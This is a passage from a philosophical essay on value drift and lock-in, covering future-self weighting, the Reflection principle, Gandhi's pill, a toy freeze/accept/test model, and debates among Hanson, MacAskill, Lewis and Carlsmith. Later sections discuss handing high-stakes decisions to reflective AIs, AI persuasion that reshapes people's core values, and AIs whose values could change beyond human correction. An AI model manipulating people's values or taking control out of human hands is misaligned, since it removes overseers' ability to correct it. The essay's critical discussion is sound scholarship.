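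Suppose a man scores a childless life at 6 and parenthood at 4, but would score parenthood at 10 if he became a parent. If he stays childless, his values won't change, so that life scores 6 for both his present and his future self. If his future self gets a weight of *w* and his present self the remaining 1 − *w*, parenthood scores

4(1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 4 + 6*w*.

This is more than 6 if *w* is more than a third. Pettigrew thinks that what a person owes to his other selves limits the weights without fixing them, so either adopting or not adopting could be rational for this man. On this view later approval counts, but it doesn't settle whether he should adopt.

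Weighting alone gives too much influence to a future self with extreme values. Suppose a pill would make the man so fond of counting blades of grass that he scored a life of it at 1,000. Even if he gave that future self a weight of only one in a hundred, counting grass would score at least 10, more than either of his other options. To exclude that option, he has to consider how the future self got its values, not only how strongly it holds them.

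### From one person to a society

Pettigrew says that changing values also raise problems for societies thinking about the far future. Treating a society as one long-lived person would not solve them, because ancestors and descendants are different people. A parent who is glad to have adopted a child is the same person who took the risk, but a woman in 1850 who gave up her values for the sake of people in 2000 would never become one of them. She should still care how their lives go, as we should care about strangers today, but that doesn't require taking on their values.

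A society's approval of a change can also leave out the people whom the change harmed. Someone whose choice turns out badly for himself is the one who judges it afterwards, but in a slave society, the masters may be proud of their way of life while nobody asks the slaves. People who died when a regime took power cannot judge it at all.

Counting everyone equally would also give present values little weight, about 1 per cent if 8 billion people alive now were counted with 800 billion descendants. A regime could then outvote its opponents by lasting long enough to indoctrinate a great many children. There is also no single group of descendants to consult, because different people would exist in different futures, and each possible population would vote for the future that contained it.

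Kokotajlo similarly distinguishes individuals from societies. He thinks most people can reasonably defer to their future selves, who will probably have reflected and learned more, though a few will have been brainwashed or misled by their own self-serving excuses. He doesn't make the same assumption about societies, where an idea may spread because it sounds good, whether or not it helps people flourish.

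### The reflection principle

Philosophers have a more exact account of when to trust a later opinion, which they worked out for beliefs. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which tells people to treat their future selves as experts. Let Cr₀(*A*) be the credence, or degree of confidence, that someone now has in a claim *A*, and Cr₁(*A*) her credence at some later time. The principle requires that

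Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

If she supposes that she will later have credence *r* in *A*, then on that supposition she should have credence *r* in it now. If she isn't sure what she will believe, she should average the possibilities. For example, if she has an even chance of ending up at 90 or at 30 per cent, she should be at 60 per cent now. Hanson relied on this kind of consistency when he argued that rational learning can't produce a predictable trend in moral opinion.

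The principle gives bad advice to anyone who expects to lose her judgement. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects counterexamples. In one, invented by David Christensen, an imaginary drug makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it has no reason to believe now that she can fly. In one of Briggs's own examples, an agnostic is considering a doctoral programme where all the professors are "voluntarists about belief". She is 90 per cent confident that their influence would make her believe in God, but this forecast is not evidence that God exists. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics whose examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would disturb his mind.

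Van Fraassen had supported the principle with an argument about betting. Suppose the woman who will take the drug is happy to sell a ticket today for one cent that pays a dollar if she can fly. Tomorrow, when she is 99 per cent sure that she can fly, she will be happy to buy it back for 98 cents, so she is certain to lose 97 cents. Briggs argues that a sure loss of this kind reveals only self-doubt, not inconsistent beliefs. The woman correctly expects to think badly tomorrow, and believing today that she can fly would not help her.

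Briggs therefore argues that people should treat their future selves as experts if they are certain that they will receive true evidence and revise their beliefs properly in response, and should come close to doing so if they are nearly certain. Spohn (2023) likewise restricts the principle to future selves who are better informed, and excludes those who are tired, forgetful, brainwashed, confused by drugs or blinded by prejudice.

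The analogue for values would be to adopt now the values you expect to hold later, provided you will reach them by learning and not by something like a drug. Harman's version for preferences, Reflection for Desires, requires a person to prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it later and that she won't then be worse placed to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

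Harman thinks the principle is false even with this condition. The young mother is reasonable, knows the facts and has not become a worse judge, but her later preference still gave her no reason to have a child at fourteen. Harman argues that beliefs always aim at the same truth, whereas the preferences a person can reasonably have change with the people she loves. He also rejects a version of the principle restricted to cases that don't involve love, because he thinks nobody has a reason to believe it once the general principle has failed. That seems too quick, because the restricted version could have support of its own. For example, if a man wants to treat strangers fairly and expects to learn that he has been treating some of them unfairly, he already has a reason to doubt his present behaviour.

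The condition is also harder to check when the change is in someone's values. If the woman who took the drug jumps off a roof, she will find out that something went wrong. A person who has slowly become indifferent to cruelty may never get such evidence, and may think his judgement has improved.

### Gandhi and the pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. But he accepts a second offer of a million dollars for a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives.

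Gandhi might be willing to take five of these pills and no more. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95 per cent of the original reluctance, and he sees little harm in going down to 90. If each version of Gandhi accepts a successor whose reluctance is 5 points lower, twenty rounds of five pills will take it from 100 to 0. Each version approved of the next, and the last may be content, but the original Gandhi would have been horrified by him.

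Armstrong, in *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, suggests a way to measure such differences in a discussion with readers. Let E_V(*U*) be how good the results would be, by the values *U*, if someone acted to get as much as possible of what the values *V* favour. The distance from *U* to *V* is then

*d*(*U*, *V*) = E_U(*U*) − E_V(*U*),

or what a person with values *U* loses, by his own standard, if someone with values *V* takes his place. Suppose the original Gandhi scores a life without any violence at 10, a life with a few fistfights at 9 and a life with murders at 0. Halfway through the pills he likes fistfights best and scores them at 10, with murders at 9. At the end he likes murders best. Each half of the change costs 1 point by the values of the man who starts that half, but the whole change costs 10 points by the values of the original Gandhi. Small losses along the way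 can therefore add up to a very large one, because each man measures his loss by different values.

According to Armstrong, a process risks going wrong in this way if it stops whenever the person at that point sees no need to go further. He compares it to a game in which two greedy players keep undercutting each other. In one version, both players start at 100 euros, both receive the lower of their two numbers, and the player who named the lower number gets 2 euros extra. One player gains by dropping to 99, and the other then gains by dropping to 98. They continue until one receives 2 euros and the other receives nothing, though neither ever made a move that left him worse off at the time.

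Even if someone approved of every step in a series of changes, people can't infer that they should approve of the end. But the original person's horror at the end doesn't show that it is bad. Someone who grew up despising people of another race may lose that contempt over thirty years, through hundreds of small changes that he welcomed. At twenty, he might have found the man he became at fifty as disgusting as Gandhi would find the murderer. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that values can move arbitrarily far without becoming arbitrarily bad. This reader cares about literature, nature and democracy, but he would not mind if his descendants replaced them with things he couldn't understand, as long as they were happy and suffered little.

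Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance, such as 95 per cent, and bind himself to it, much as Parfit's nobleman did. This works for a pill with a known dose, but it is harder for a society whose values change in many ways at once and whose members can't predict which changes they will later see as corrections.

### Approving processes instead of outcomes

The man who lost his contempt changed because he met people and learned that he had been wrong about them, while Gandhi changed because he swallowed a chemical that would have worked just as well on a saint as on a tyrant. This suggests that people should approve in advance only of values that come from a process they trust, and should judge all others when they see them.

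Karnofsky is looking for what he calls future-proof ethics, moral views that he would still accept after further moral progress. His best candidate is to apply a few general principles consistently, do the most good for the greatest number, and count every being that can feel pleasure or suffer. Some readers replied that he was assuming the answer, because nobody knows that people in the future will think this way. One pointed out that Catholics could also lay down a systematic code, accept whatever it implies, and call it future-proof.

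In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Karnofsky said that he asks what he would think if he had done the kinds of things he expects to lead to progress, such as learning and reflecting more, rather than what he will actually think in the future. The two answers may differ, because he might grow lazier or more bitter instead. His approach resembles ideal-observer views, although he doesn't suppose that his improved self would know everything.

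Kokotajlo accepts a version of the proposal. He would defer to certain processes, and if he learned that his future self or a future society had reached a conclusion by following them, he would become much more confident in it. But he can't say exactly what these processes are or which past improvements came from them. He regards it as an open question whether the ordinary spread of ideas through society is one of these processes.

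Ammann tries to explain what makes a process of value change legitimate, regardless of which values result. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he hears what a friend hears in the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever videos a recommendation system offers and ends up obsessed with jazz. Most people would object to how Elsa came to love jazz but not to how Daniel did, even though the result is the same.

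Ammann explains this by how much each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time. The cult exploited Elsa's psychology in ways that took away this freedom. Finley is somewhere in between, because nobody forced them to watch, but a company designed the system partly to keep them watching. Daniel's case also fits what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. In Ammann's summary, an aspiring person has only a faint grasp of some good and works to appreciate it fully, and so guides himself towards a new value.

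Ammann's criterion excludes some changes that people might welcome. It would forbid anyone to press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless each person could back out. One reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle is dangerous, and argued that a person might sensibly agree to a change he could not interrupt. Ammann admits that her criterion will exclude some good changes, but thinks giving it up would risk much worse changes.

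### Propaganda, habit and argument

Suppose a government controls every newspaper and for thirty years prints nothing about immigrants except true stories of crimes they committed. Most citizens come to want immigrants to have no rights, and they are glad to have learned the truth. A perfectly rational reader would have allowed for how the government chose the stories, but few real readers would. On Ammann's account, the change was illegitimate because the citizens had no way to find the missing stories and correct their views. The change also fails Karnofsky's test, since a person who had learned more would have known about the immigrants who committed no crimes.

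Slow habituation is harder to judge because it can happen without deception. A town might vote for cameras in its bank, then in its streets, and finally, forty years later, in its homes. The residents debate every proposal and could reject any of them. Each vote seems to meet Ammann's standard, but the series looks much like Gandhi's pills. People therefore need to compare the result with where they began, as well as test each step. Armstrong similarly proposes penalising a process for moving far from its starting values.

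But habit also removes reactions that people are better off without. A student nurse faints at her first operation and is calm at her tenth. A man who feels uneasy around his first foreign colleague may, a year later, hardly notice where she comes from. The nurse never valued fainting, and the man can see by his old standards that his unease had no basis. If the townspeople can say only that they no longer mind the cameras, they have not answered their own earlier objection. It is therefore a useful test to remind people of their original objection and ask them to answer it. The test is imperfect, because people who have changed may also have become better at making excuses.

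Persuasion by argument seems the most trustworthy of the three, because listeners can examine the reasons and reject them. But Briggs discusses Patrick Maher's example of a magician so eloquent that he can convince you he knows how a fair coin landed. If a speaker can persuade nine listeners in ten of whichever side he takes, his persuading you is not evidence that his side is right. You could hear an equally able opponent, check the speaker's facts and wait a month before changing your life. The agnostic choosing a doctoral programme should also be suspicious, because she can predict the result before hearing any arguments.

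Listing the permitted methods is not enough to make persuasion safe either. Armstrong, writing about AI systems that learn what people value, considers a rule that would let an AI persuade people only through relaxed conversation. He doubts that anyone can define "relaxed conversation" or "coercion" well enough. He also thinks a rule that works between humans might fail with an AI that could change someone's core values just by talking.

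### Whether trusted processes depend on present values

A critic can object that people's present values determine which processes they trust. A medieval monk might have trusted prayer, scripture and obedience to his abbot, and distrusted unrestricted debate. A modern liberal trusts debate and would regard the monk's upbringing as indoctrination. If the liberal approves only of values that come from processes she trusts, she seems to be choosing her descendants' values indirectly.

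She can reply that people agree more about processes than about outcomes. The monk and the liberal both want to know whether a document is a forgery, and neither wants to be drugged or tricked into a new opinion. Knowing the facts helps people pursue almost any aim. But this agreement covers only part of the list. If the monk thinks pride corrupts moral reasoning and only obedience can cure it, he and the liberal will disagree about whether further reflection makes a person wiser.

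She can also point out that a process may correct itself. Doctors who relied on experience learned from it that they needed to compare treated patients with untreated ones. People who value argument can likewise hear arguments that some kinds of argument mislead them. This gives them some protection against errors in the standards they started with, but a process that passes its own test is not always reliable. Elsa's cult, for example, may have a procedure for answering doubts that always favors the cult.

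Ammann concedes much of the objection. One of her readers worried that powerful people had caused many past changes in values for their own purposes, for example by encouraging enthusiasm for war. She agreed that nobody can fully escape the ideas of their own time. People can only look for processes that sometimes show them the limits of those ideas. Pre-approval doesn't escape them either, since someone who promises to accept whatever comes is also relying on a present view about whom to trust.

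Armstrong doesn't want to rely only on the process by which values change. He thinks that if the eventual values are good, people should be able to tell now that they are at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. He is unenthusiastic about pursuing a moral truth that people today expect to find awful. If its defenders are confident that it is good, he says, they should let him add some connection to present values, since this would change little if they are right and would help if they are wrong.

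A slaveholder in 1850 could have asked for the same connection to his own values. That might not have protected slavery, because his beliefs about cruelty or fairness could have counted against it. But if he valued white supremacy for its own sake, as some speakers Dai quoted did, a strong connection would have blocked an improvement. How strong the connection should be therefore depends on how likely present values are to be badly wrong and how likely even a trusted process is to err.

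## Weighing the risk of drift against the chance of progress

### Freezing, accepting or testing

A simple model shows how these two chances trade off. Suppose a society faces a stream of possible changes in its values. It can freeze its present values and refuse every change, accept every change, or accept only changes that pass a test, such as whether they come from a trusted process. Let *p* be the chance that a change is an improvement, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. The test admits a share *s* of the good changes and a share *f* of the bad ones. On average, each possible change is then worth

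0 if the society freezes its values,

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* if it accepts everything, and

*psG* − (1 − *p*)*fL* if it uses the test.

If *G* = 10, *L* = 30, *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.2, a bad change does three times as much harm as a good one does good, and the test rejects 30% of good changes and accepts 20% of bad ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. With them, accepting every change is worth 40*p* − 30, and testing is worth 13*p* − 6.

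| Chance of improvement (*p*) | Freeze | Accept all | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −18 | −2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −6 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 8 | 6.35 |

Testing is best when *p* is between about 0.46 and 0.89. Below that range, the bad changes that pass the test do more harm than the good ones do good, so freezing is better. Above it, bad changes are so rare that the test loses more by rejecting good changes than it saves by blocking bad ones, so accepting everything is better. The row for 0.6 matters most for pre-approval, because most changes there are improvements, yet accepting them all still loses an average of 6 points per change. With these figures, pre-approval is the best policy only if good changes outnumber bad ones by more than eight to one. A defender could reply that bad changes do less harm than these figures assume. If *L* were 10, accepting everything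 would be best once *p* passed about 0.73.

The test also has to do better than chance. If it admitted half of the good changes and half of the bad ones, testing would always be worth half as much as accepting everything, so it would never be the best of the three options.

### What the numbers leave out

Estimating *G* and *L* requires choosing a standard, since the same change can be a gain by the new values and a loss by the old ones. Even people who hold carefully developed moral theories can disagree about whether a change is good. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives an example from population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. Totalists judge a population by its total welfare, so they may prefer an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Critical-level theorists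 think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level, so they might consider the totalist's ideal world worse than an empty one.

In the model, every bad change is also equally harmful, although a change that people can undo does much less harm than one they can't. Suppose a good change is worth 1 point a year, and a society that wrongly refuses it adopts it ten years later and so loses 10 points. A bad change takes away 1 point a year until people undo it after thirty years, for a loss of 30 points. These assumptions give the figures above. If nobody can undo the bad change for a thousand years, *L* is 1,000, and even testing is better than freezing only when *p* is above about 0.97.

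The test can drift as well. People apply it with the values they have at the time, and a change they admit today may affect how they judge the next one. Suppose a society stops teaching children to question officials, and its test comes to admit half of the bad changes instead of a fifth. If *p* is 0.6, the average value of each possible change falls from 1.8 points to −1.8. The citizens may not notice, because people who have become more trusting will probably think the test is working well.

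### Whether attachment to present values is a bias

People may also put *L* too high simply because they are used to their present values. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews evidence that people often prefer an option because it is the existing one. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had much more reliable service than the other. About 60 per cent of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's.

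Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity should consider whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present amount is better than a slightly higher or lower one. In Bostrom and Ord's example, many people object to raising human intelligence with a safe treatment, but hardly any of them want to lower it.

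The same question applies to values. Someone who thinks his country would go wrong by caring either more or less about foreigners has to explain why it cares exactly the right amount now. He could appeal to the disruption of changing, or to risk. But Bostrom and Ord point out that a change might also turn out better than anyone expected, so uncertainty favours the present only if the possible losses are greater than the possible gains when both are weighted by probability.

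The man could answer that his values are not an arbitrary setting. We can test attitudes to intelligence in this way because we judge intelligence by something else, such as its effects on people's lives. But if he judges a change in his values by his present values, the present ones will come out best even if he is unbiased, because they are the standard he is using.

This is a good answer for whatever he ultimately judges by, but it may not cover everything he hopes to defend. He probably judges his country's concern for foreigners by a more basic standard, such as fairness, and it would be a coincidence if the present level were exactly what fairness requires. So he can use the answer to defend fairness, but he still needs a reason to think the present level of concern is right.

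Bostrom and Ord also extend the test with a story about a poisoned water supply. The poison will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison disappears, and people are about to become cleverer than they ever were. It would be absurd to put the poison back. Similarly, a pollutant might make people less kind while better schooling makes up for it. If the pollutant later disappeared, hardly anyone would want it back, so someone who had objected to making people kinder should suspect a bias. When neither direction of change is obviously better, as with a preference for tact over honesty, people might reasonably want to restore the old balance.

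These tests work best for small changes. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the tests are less conclusive for very large ones, because a wide range of settings is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. People who fear value drift mostly worry about large changes.

### The case against control

Freezing scores zero in the model, as if keeping values as they are had no downside. If freezing lost 5 points for every change it prevented, testing would beat it whenever *p* was above about 0.08. Hanson thinks the downside would be enormous, and he doubts that control is possible or fair.

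In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Lantz paraphrases several conversations in which Hanson made this case. One was with Katja Grace, an AI researcher who wanted the long-term future to contain things she thinks are good. Hanson told her that values would keep changing with circumstances, and that delaying the process to gain more control would probably make no difference in the long run. He also asked why our descendants shouldn't choose what to become, as we do. He compared controlling their values to deciding in 1960 that all future computers must be like the ones people wanted then. Even twenty years of thinking about computers before building any would have taught people little, because they learned about computers mostly by making them.

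The comparison with computers supports leaving people free to experiment with how they reach their goals. People in 1960 wanted to calculate faster and more cheaply, and later computers were better by that standard. If our descendants stop caring about what we care about, we may share no such standard with them. The appeal to fairness is stronger, since most people would resent being bound by the values of 1700. But fairness also matters to anyone future people might enslave, and those victims would presumably be glad if earlier generations had made slavery harder to restore.

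Hanson also asked how general a value has to be before someone insists on keeping it. A person might not mind losing one song as long as people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop as long as people still like music. They might even accept the end of music if people enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. Hanson said it bothered him that he could find no principle for where to stop. Grace replied that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. Her reply seems right as far as it goes, because uncertainty about where to stop doesn't make every point equally acceptable. Someone who can't decide whether losing hip hop matters can still be sure that a world without any enjoyment would be a loss.

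Hanson worries most that people might succeed in preventing change. He fears that humanity will coordinate worldwide to avoid strange futures, stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He thinks people made a smaller mistake of this kind with nuclear power, which he believes could have given them ten times as much energy. Once colonists leave for another star, nobody can enforce common rules, and their descendants may fill a vast region of space over the next billion years. Hanson would choose that future even though those descendants would seem very weird to us and have very different values.

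The loss he describes is real, but people can recognise it using the values they already hold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who talked with him later, agreed that giving up nuclear energy was a mistake, and thinks people would see this if they could look at the richer world they missed. That gives them a reason not to ban useful technology out of fear, but it doesn't show that growth is worth having if the people or machines that benefit from it no longer care about anything we consider good.

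Hanson extends the argument to AI. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he calls future AIs "literally our descendants" and says that fighting them because they are strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he says that our biological descendants' values would also depart from ours, and that if this happened soon enough, we would still be alive and in conflict with people more powerful than we are. Hanson (2012) noted, in a comment on a paper about AI, that faster change brings more of this conflict because more change then happens within each lifetime.

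Something can be a mistake in evolutionary terms without being morally wrong. Bostrom and Ord point out that cruelty and cheating may have helped people's ancestors reproduce while making human lives worse. If ordinary descendants would eventually have values as foreign as those of a badly designed AI, Hanson's comparison could also be a reason to worry more about ordinary drift, rather than less about AI as he concludes.

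### Lewis on power over successors

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis made an older objection to control in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's power over nature always turns out to be the power of some people over others, including earlier generations over later ones. If one generation learned to shape its descendants as it liked, through eugenics and scientific education, those descendants would be weaker than any people before them. They might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have decided how they used them. Even within the dominant generation, only a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would decide for billions.

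Lewis had no objection to teaching values. He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao and thought all cultures had broadly recognised. A Roman father who believes it is fitting to die for one's country can teach this to his son as an old bird teaches a young one to fly, because he thinks the same law binds them both. Lewis compared a father who doesn't believe it, but teaches it because the belief is useful, to a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes they know nothing about. He expected the conditioners to reject the Tao, which would leave them with only their own desires to guide them and make their rule a tyranny.

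Carlsmith takes this seriously because he thinks AI could put some people now alive in roughly the conditioners' position. He agrees that if there is a moral truth, it would be terrible to lose sight of it. But he thinks Lewis tries to frighten readers into believing in the Tao and gives them hardly any advice on what to do if it doesn't exist. If shaping someone's values without the Tao were always tyranny, ordinary parents would be tyrants. A mother who teaches her small child to share can't first ask whether the child would approve on reflection, because the child has no settled values yet.

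Carlsmith also distinguishes between changing a person and deciding who will exist. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would be glad to exist. Diverting the boulder is different from altering the brain of an Alice who already exists. Bob still thinks about his options and acts on what he cares about, just as he would if chance had produced him, so you haven't enslaved him, even if you know exactly what he will choose to do with his life. Lewis writes as if each generation gains freedom by taking it from the next, but Carlsmith denies that the total amount of freedom is fixed.

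His argument doesn't make all such influence acceptable. For example, he thinks it would be unacceptable for a dictator to fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, even though none of them would have had their minds altered and all would be glad to exist. For people who already exist, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they consent, understand what they are agreeing to and can walk away. The method matters too. He is happy for someone to try to change his moral views with a thought experiment but not by adjusting his neurons. He would allow an exception in an emergency, such as using a dart to make a Nazi instantly kind when the Nazi is about to shoot five children. The dart would be justified because the Nazi was about to commit murder, not merely because his values were different, so the same reasoning would not permit anyone to use it on a peaceful neighbour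 with an odd passion for paperclips.

Carlsmith points out that if some people decline to influence the future, other people will shape it, or chance and natural selection will. He sees no reason why these should always be better sources of values than deliberate choice, and he notes that nature has also produced smallpox and dementia. But he wants humanity to become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice, and he thinks it should decide in a way that is fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. Part of Lewis's objection therefore holds whether or not the Tao exists, because a few people deciding for billions could make a mistake that the rest couldn't correct.

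### The case against leaving drift alone

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how a civilisation might gradually lose everything we value without anybody intending it. He imagined a future in which people run as software, as in Hanson's em world, and compete for work. They save effort by replacing parts of their minds with standard modules bought from specialists. They might replace their arithmetic first and their planning later. Eventually the economy consists of modules trading with one another, and nobody is conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared such a society to a Disneyland with no children.

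In another version, minds stay conscious but lose their pleasures. People who spend time on jokes, games, friendship or art fall behind those who only work, and after enough rounds of copying, hardly anyone still does these things. Humans may have evolved some of these pastimes partly to show off their health and intelligence, and in the future a reliable certificate might do that with less effort.

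These scenarios are only possibilities, and they depend on facts that nobody knows, such as whether a conscious mind costs more to run than an unconscious one that does the same work. Hanson gave Grace a reason for optimism about consciousness. He said that if customers care whether AIs have experiences, companies will have a reason to make AIs that do, and that this may be cheap. Grace wasn't sure that customers would care, and suspected that many people would prefer an assistant or a cook with no inner life. Even if Hanson is right about present customers, companies would keep making conscious AIs only as long as future customers wanted them, and what customers want could drift too.

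In Bostrom's scenario, past progress is a weak reason to let values drift. In the model, *p* could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 because competition began to reward different traits, and a society that had learned to accept every change would keep accepting them. Each change would also make someone more productive, giving people an immediate reason to adopt it.

His remedy was a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or even a widely shared moral code that people reliably enforced, and it could tax competition or subsidise the activities that competition threatened. But a power strong enough to prevent this kind of drift might also be able to cause value lock-in.

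### Keeping moral options open

MacAskill tries to avoid both drift and premature lock-in. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his proposals. Because present values may be badly wrong, MacAskill wants humanity to make as much moral progress as it can before anything fixes its values for good. Ideally, people would have a "long reflection", many centuries safe from catastrophe in which to work out what a good society would be like. Until then, he wants people to prevent smaller lock-ins, protect free speech and encourage political experiments. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much like laws against monopolies.

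He recognises a difficulty he calls the lock-in paradox. If people leave everything to competition, the ideologies that produce the strongest armies may suppress all the others. To keep values open to change, people therefore have to make some institutions and ideas very hard to change.

Hanson doubts that the institutions would stay within those limits. He thinks MacAskill overlooks the danger that any authority able to limit competition between nations for centuries could also lock in its own values. Competition might make values converge in the long run, but Hanson guesses that central regulation would make them converge much faster. He suspects that many people like such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a competition. He acknowledges that MacAskill is less sure of present values than they are.

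Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects suggestions that a long reflection last anywhere from centuries to millions of years. Over such long periods, Hanson expects people to get used to a static world and start to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, small groups could block every proposal to do so, and it might never end. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restrictions on physical progress could also weaken people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress at all. People often learn what they value by trying new ways of living, as they learned about computers by building them.

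But Hanson also weakens the case for fearing lock-in. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make lock-in possible because software can last forever and copy itself exactly. Hanson replies that cities and companies can also last indefinitely, yet their values change, and that old software tends to decay. If values are this hard to keep stable, a central authority would struggle to preserve its own for very long, though it could still do a great deal of harm in the meantime.

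The two men agree on more than the dispute suggests. Both favour experiments with different institutions, and Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they think about an especially important decision. For instance, a thirty-year delay before anyone edits the genes that affect human emotions would leave that choice open without requiring a world government to supervise every other change.

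### Leaving the decision to AI

Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, wants humans eventually to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs. These AIs would think about moral questions and change their aims when they found good reasons to, rather than copy present human values. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans have always made serious moral errors and would probably ignore advice they didn't like. For example, most people have never considered whether the suffering of wild animals matters, and they might not be interested in a clever AI's opinion about it.

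The essay compares three outcomes. In the best, the world follows the correct values, if there are any. In the second, it follows a compromise among reasonable moral views, weighted by how many people would hold each one after reflection. In the third, unguided drift, nobody aims at any particular set of values. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best outcome, and unguided drift less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. That would put unguided drift below 1 per cent of the value of the best outcome, though nobody can check these guesses.

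Reflective AIs could end up with values that humans find alien, but the essay argues that this is no special objection to them. Over very long periods, values either stay roughly the same or drift. Keeping them the same would require lock-in, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on every later society. If values drift, they will become alien whether or not AIs reflect.

The dilemma leaves out how fast values change and who can object as they do. If human values take a thousand years to become alien, thirty or forty generations can resist or reverse parts of the change. An AI's values might change as much in an afternoon, and the people who had given it control could no longer stop it. Bentham's Bulldog offers a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs control distant regions of space. This would protect people who mainly care about life near Earth, but not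 those who would be horrified by what the AIs created elsewhere.

The essay sets conditions that AIs should meet before anyone gives them control. They should have no hidden aims, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have shown good judgment in less important decisions, such as how to run a company. They should also be good at philosophy, which people could check by asking professional philosophers. This last condition is the hardest to verify. Philosophers can judge arguments they understand, but humans would need the AIs most on questions where the right answer seems wrong to every philosopher. In the model, a permanent transfer of control has a very large *L*, so even a small chance of trusting the wrong AI could outweigh the expected gain.

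AIs that wanted whatever people want might not preserve present values either, because people could use AI to change their own desires. They might take drugs to remove unwelcome desires, edit their children's genes, connect their brains to machines, or spend their days with media that an AI had designed to persuade them. The AIs would then be shaping the wishes they were supposed to follow. One writer who worries about this compares it to a self-driving car that steers wherever the weather vane on its own bonnet points.

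The majority might approve of every step after careful thought, as each version of Gandhi approved of the next pill, and the society might still end up with nothing we would recognise as human values. Some people reply that a highly intelligent AI would see this coming and prevent it. But an AI that follows people's current wishes has no reason to give the views of people from 2026 more weight than those of the people it serves, who like their new values. Others would have AIs fix everyone's terminal values at the start and allow only instrumental ones to change. That is the policy of freezing, and it is harder to carry out because most people can't say which of their values are terminal. A woman may not know whether she wants children for their own sake, for company in old age, or because everyone she admires has them.

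### Reversible change, plural societies and minimum commitments

People who reject both freezing and pre-approval still have to live with changes they can't fully judge. They can limit the harm by making changes reversible. Suppose a change has a 0.8 chance of being worth 10 points and a 0.2 chance of costing 30. Adopting it permanently is worth 2 points on average. If people can try it first and undo it at a total cost of 3 points when it fails, it is worth

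0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4.

This is the reasoning behind the laws that Williams wanted to lapse unless people renewed them. But repealing a law is easier than undoing the attitudes that grew up under it. After thirty years of cameras in every home, many of the people voting on whether to remove them would never have known privacy. Reversibility is also a drawback when the change is good. Freed slaves could hardly have built secure lives if every parliament had to vote again on whether they should stay free.

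People can also spread the risk by letting different societies live by different values. If ten societies each make an independent change with a 0.6 chance of being an improvement, the chance that all ten go wrong is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 4 in 10 if the whole world makes a single change together. Separate societies can also compare results and copy what works. Forethought thinks compromise and trade between groups with different values is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible, but only under the right conditions.

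Variety also has a drawback, because by the same calculation the chance that at least one of the ten societies goes wrong is more than 99 per cent. People in that society have to live with the result, including children who didn't choose it. Even good societies may not survive beside aggressive neighbours. The arrangement works best if people are free to leave, but a cruel government has a strong reason to stop them, so someone else has to be willing to help.

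For this reason, many people would protect a few minimum commitments from both drift and experiment, such as bans on slavery and torture, freedom to criticise and to leave, and a rule against altering anyone's mind without their consent. Germany's 1949 constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity. In the model, such rules exclude changes whose *L* is so large that no realistic *p* would justify the risk. They leave people free to change their minds about almost everything else.

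But the list itself may contain mistakes. The Corwin Amendment was also meant to put a commitment beyond the reach of later majorities, and it would have protected slavery. Protecting mainly what people need to discover and correct errors, such as free speech, could reduce this danger. That still wouldn't be enough for animals or for digital minds designed never to complain, which could not use free speech to defend themselves. A general rule like "respect human dignity" can also change its meaning while its wording stays the same, and a very precise one may fit badly with circumstances that nobody imagined when it was written. And some authority has to enforce the commitments on societies that reject them, which gives it some of the power over other people's values that both Lewis and Hanson feared.
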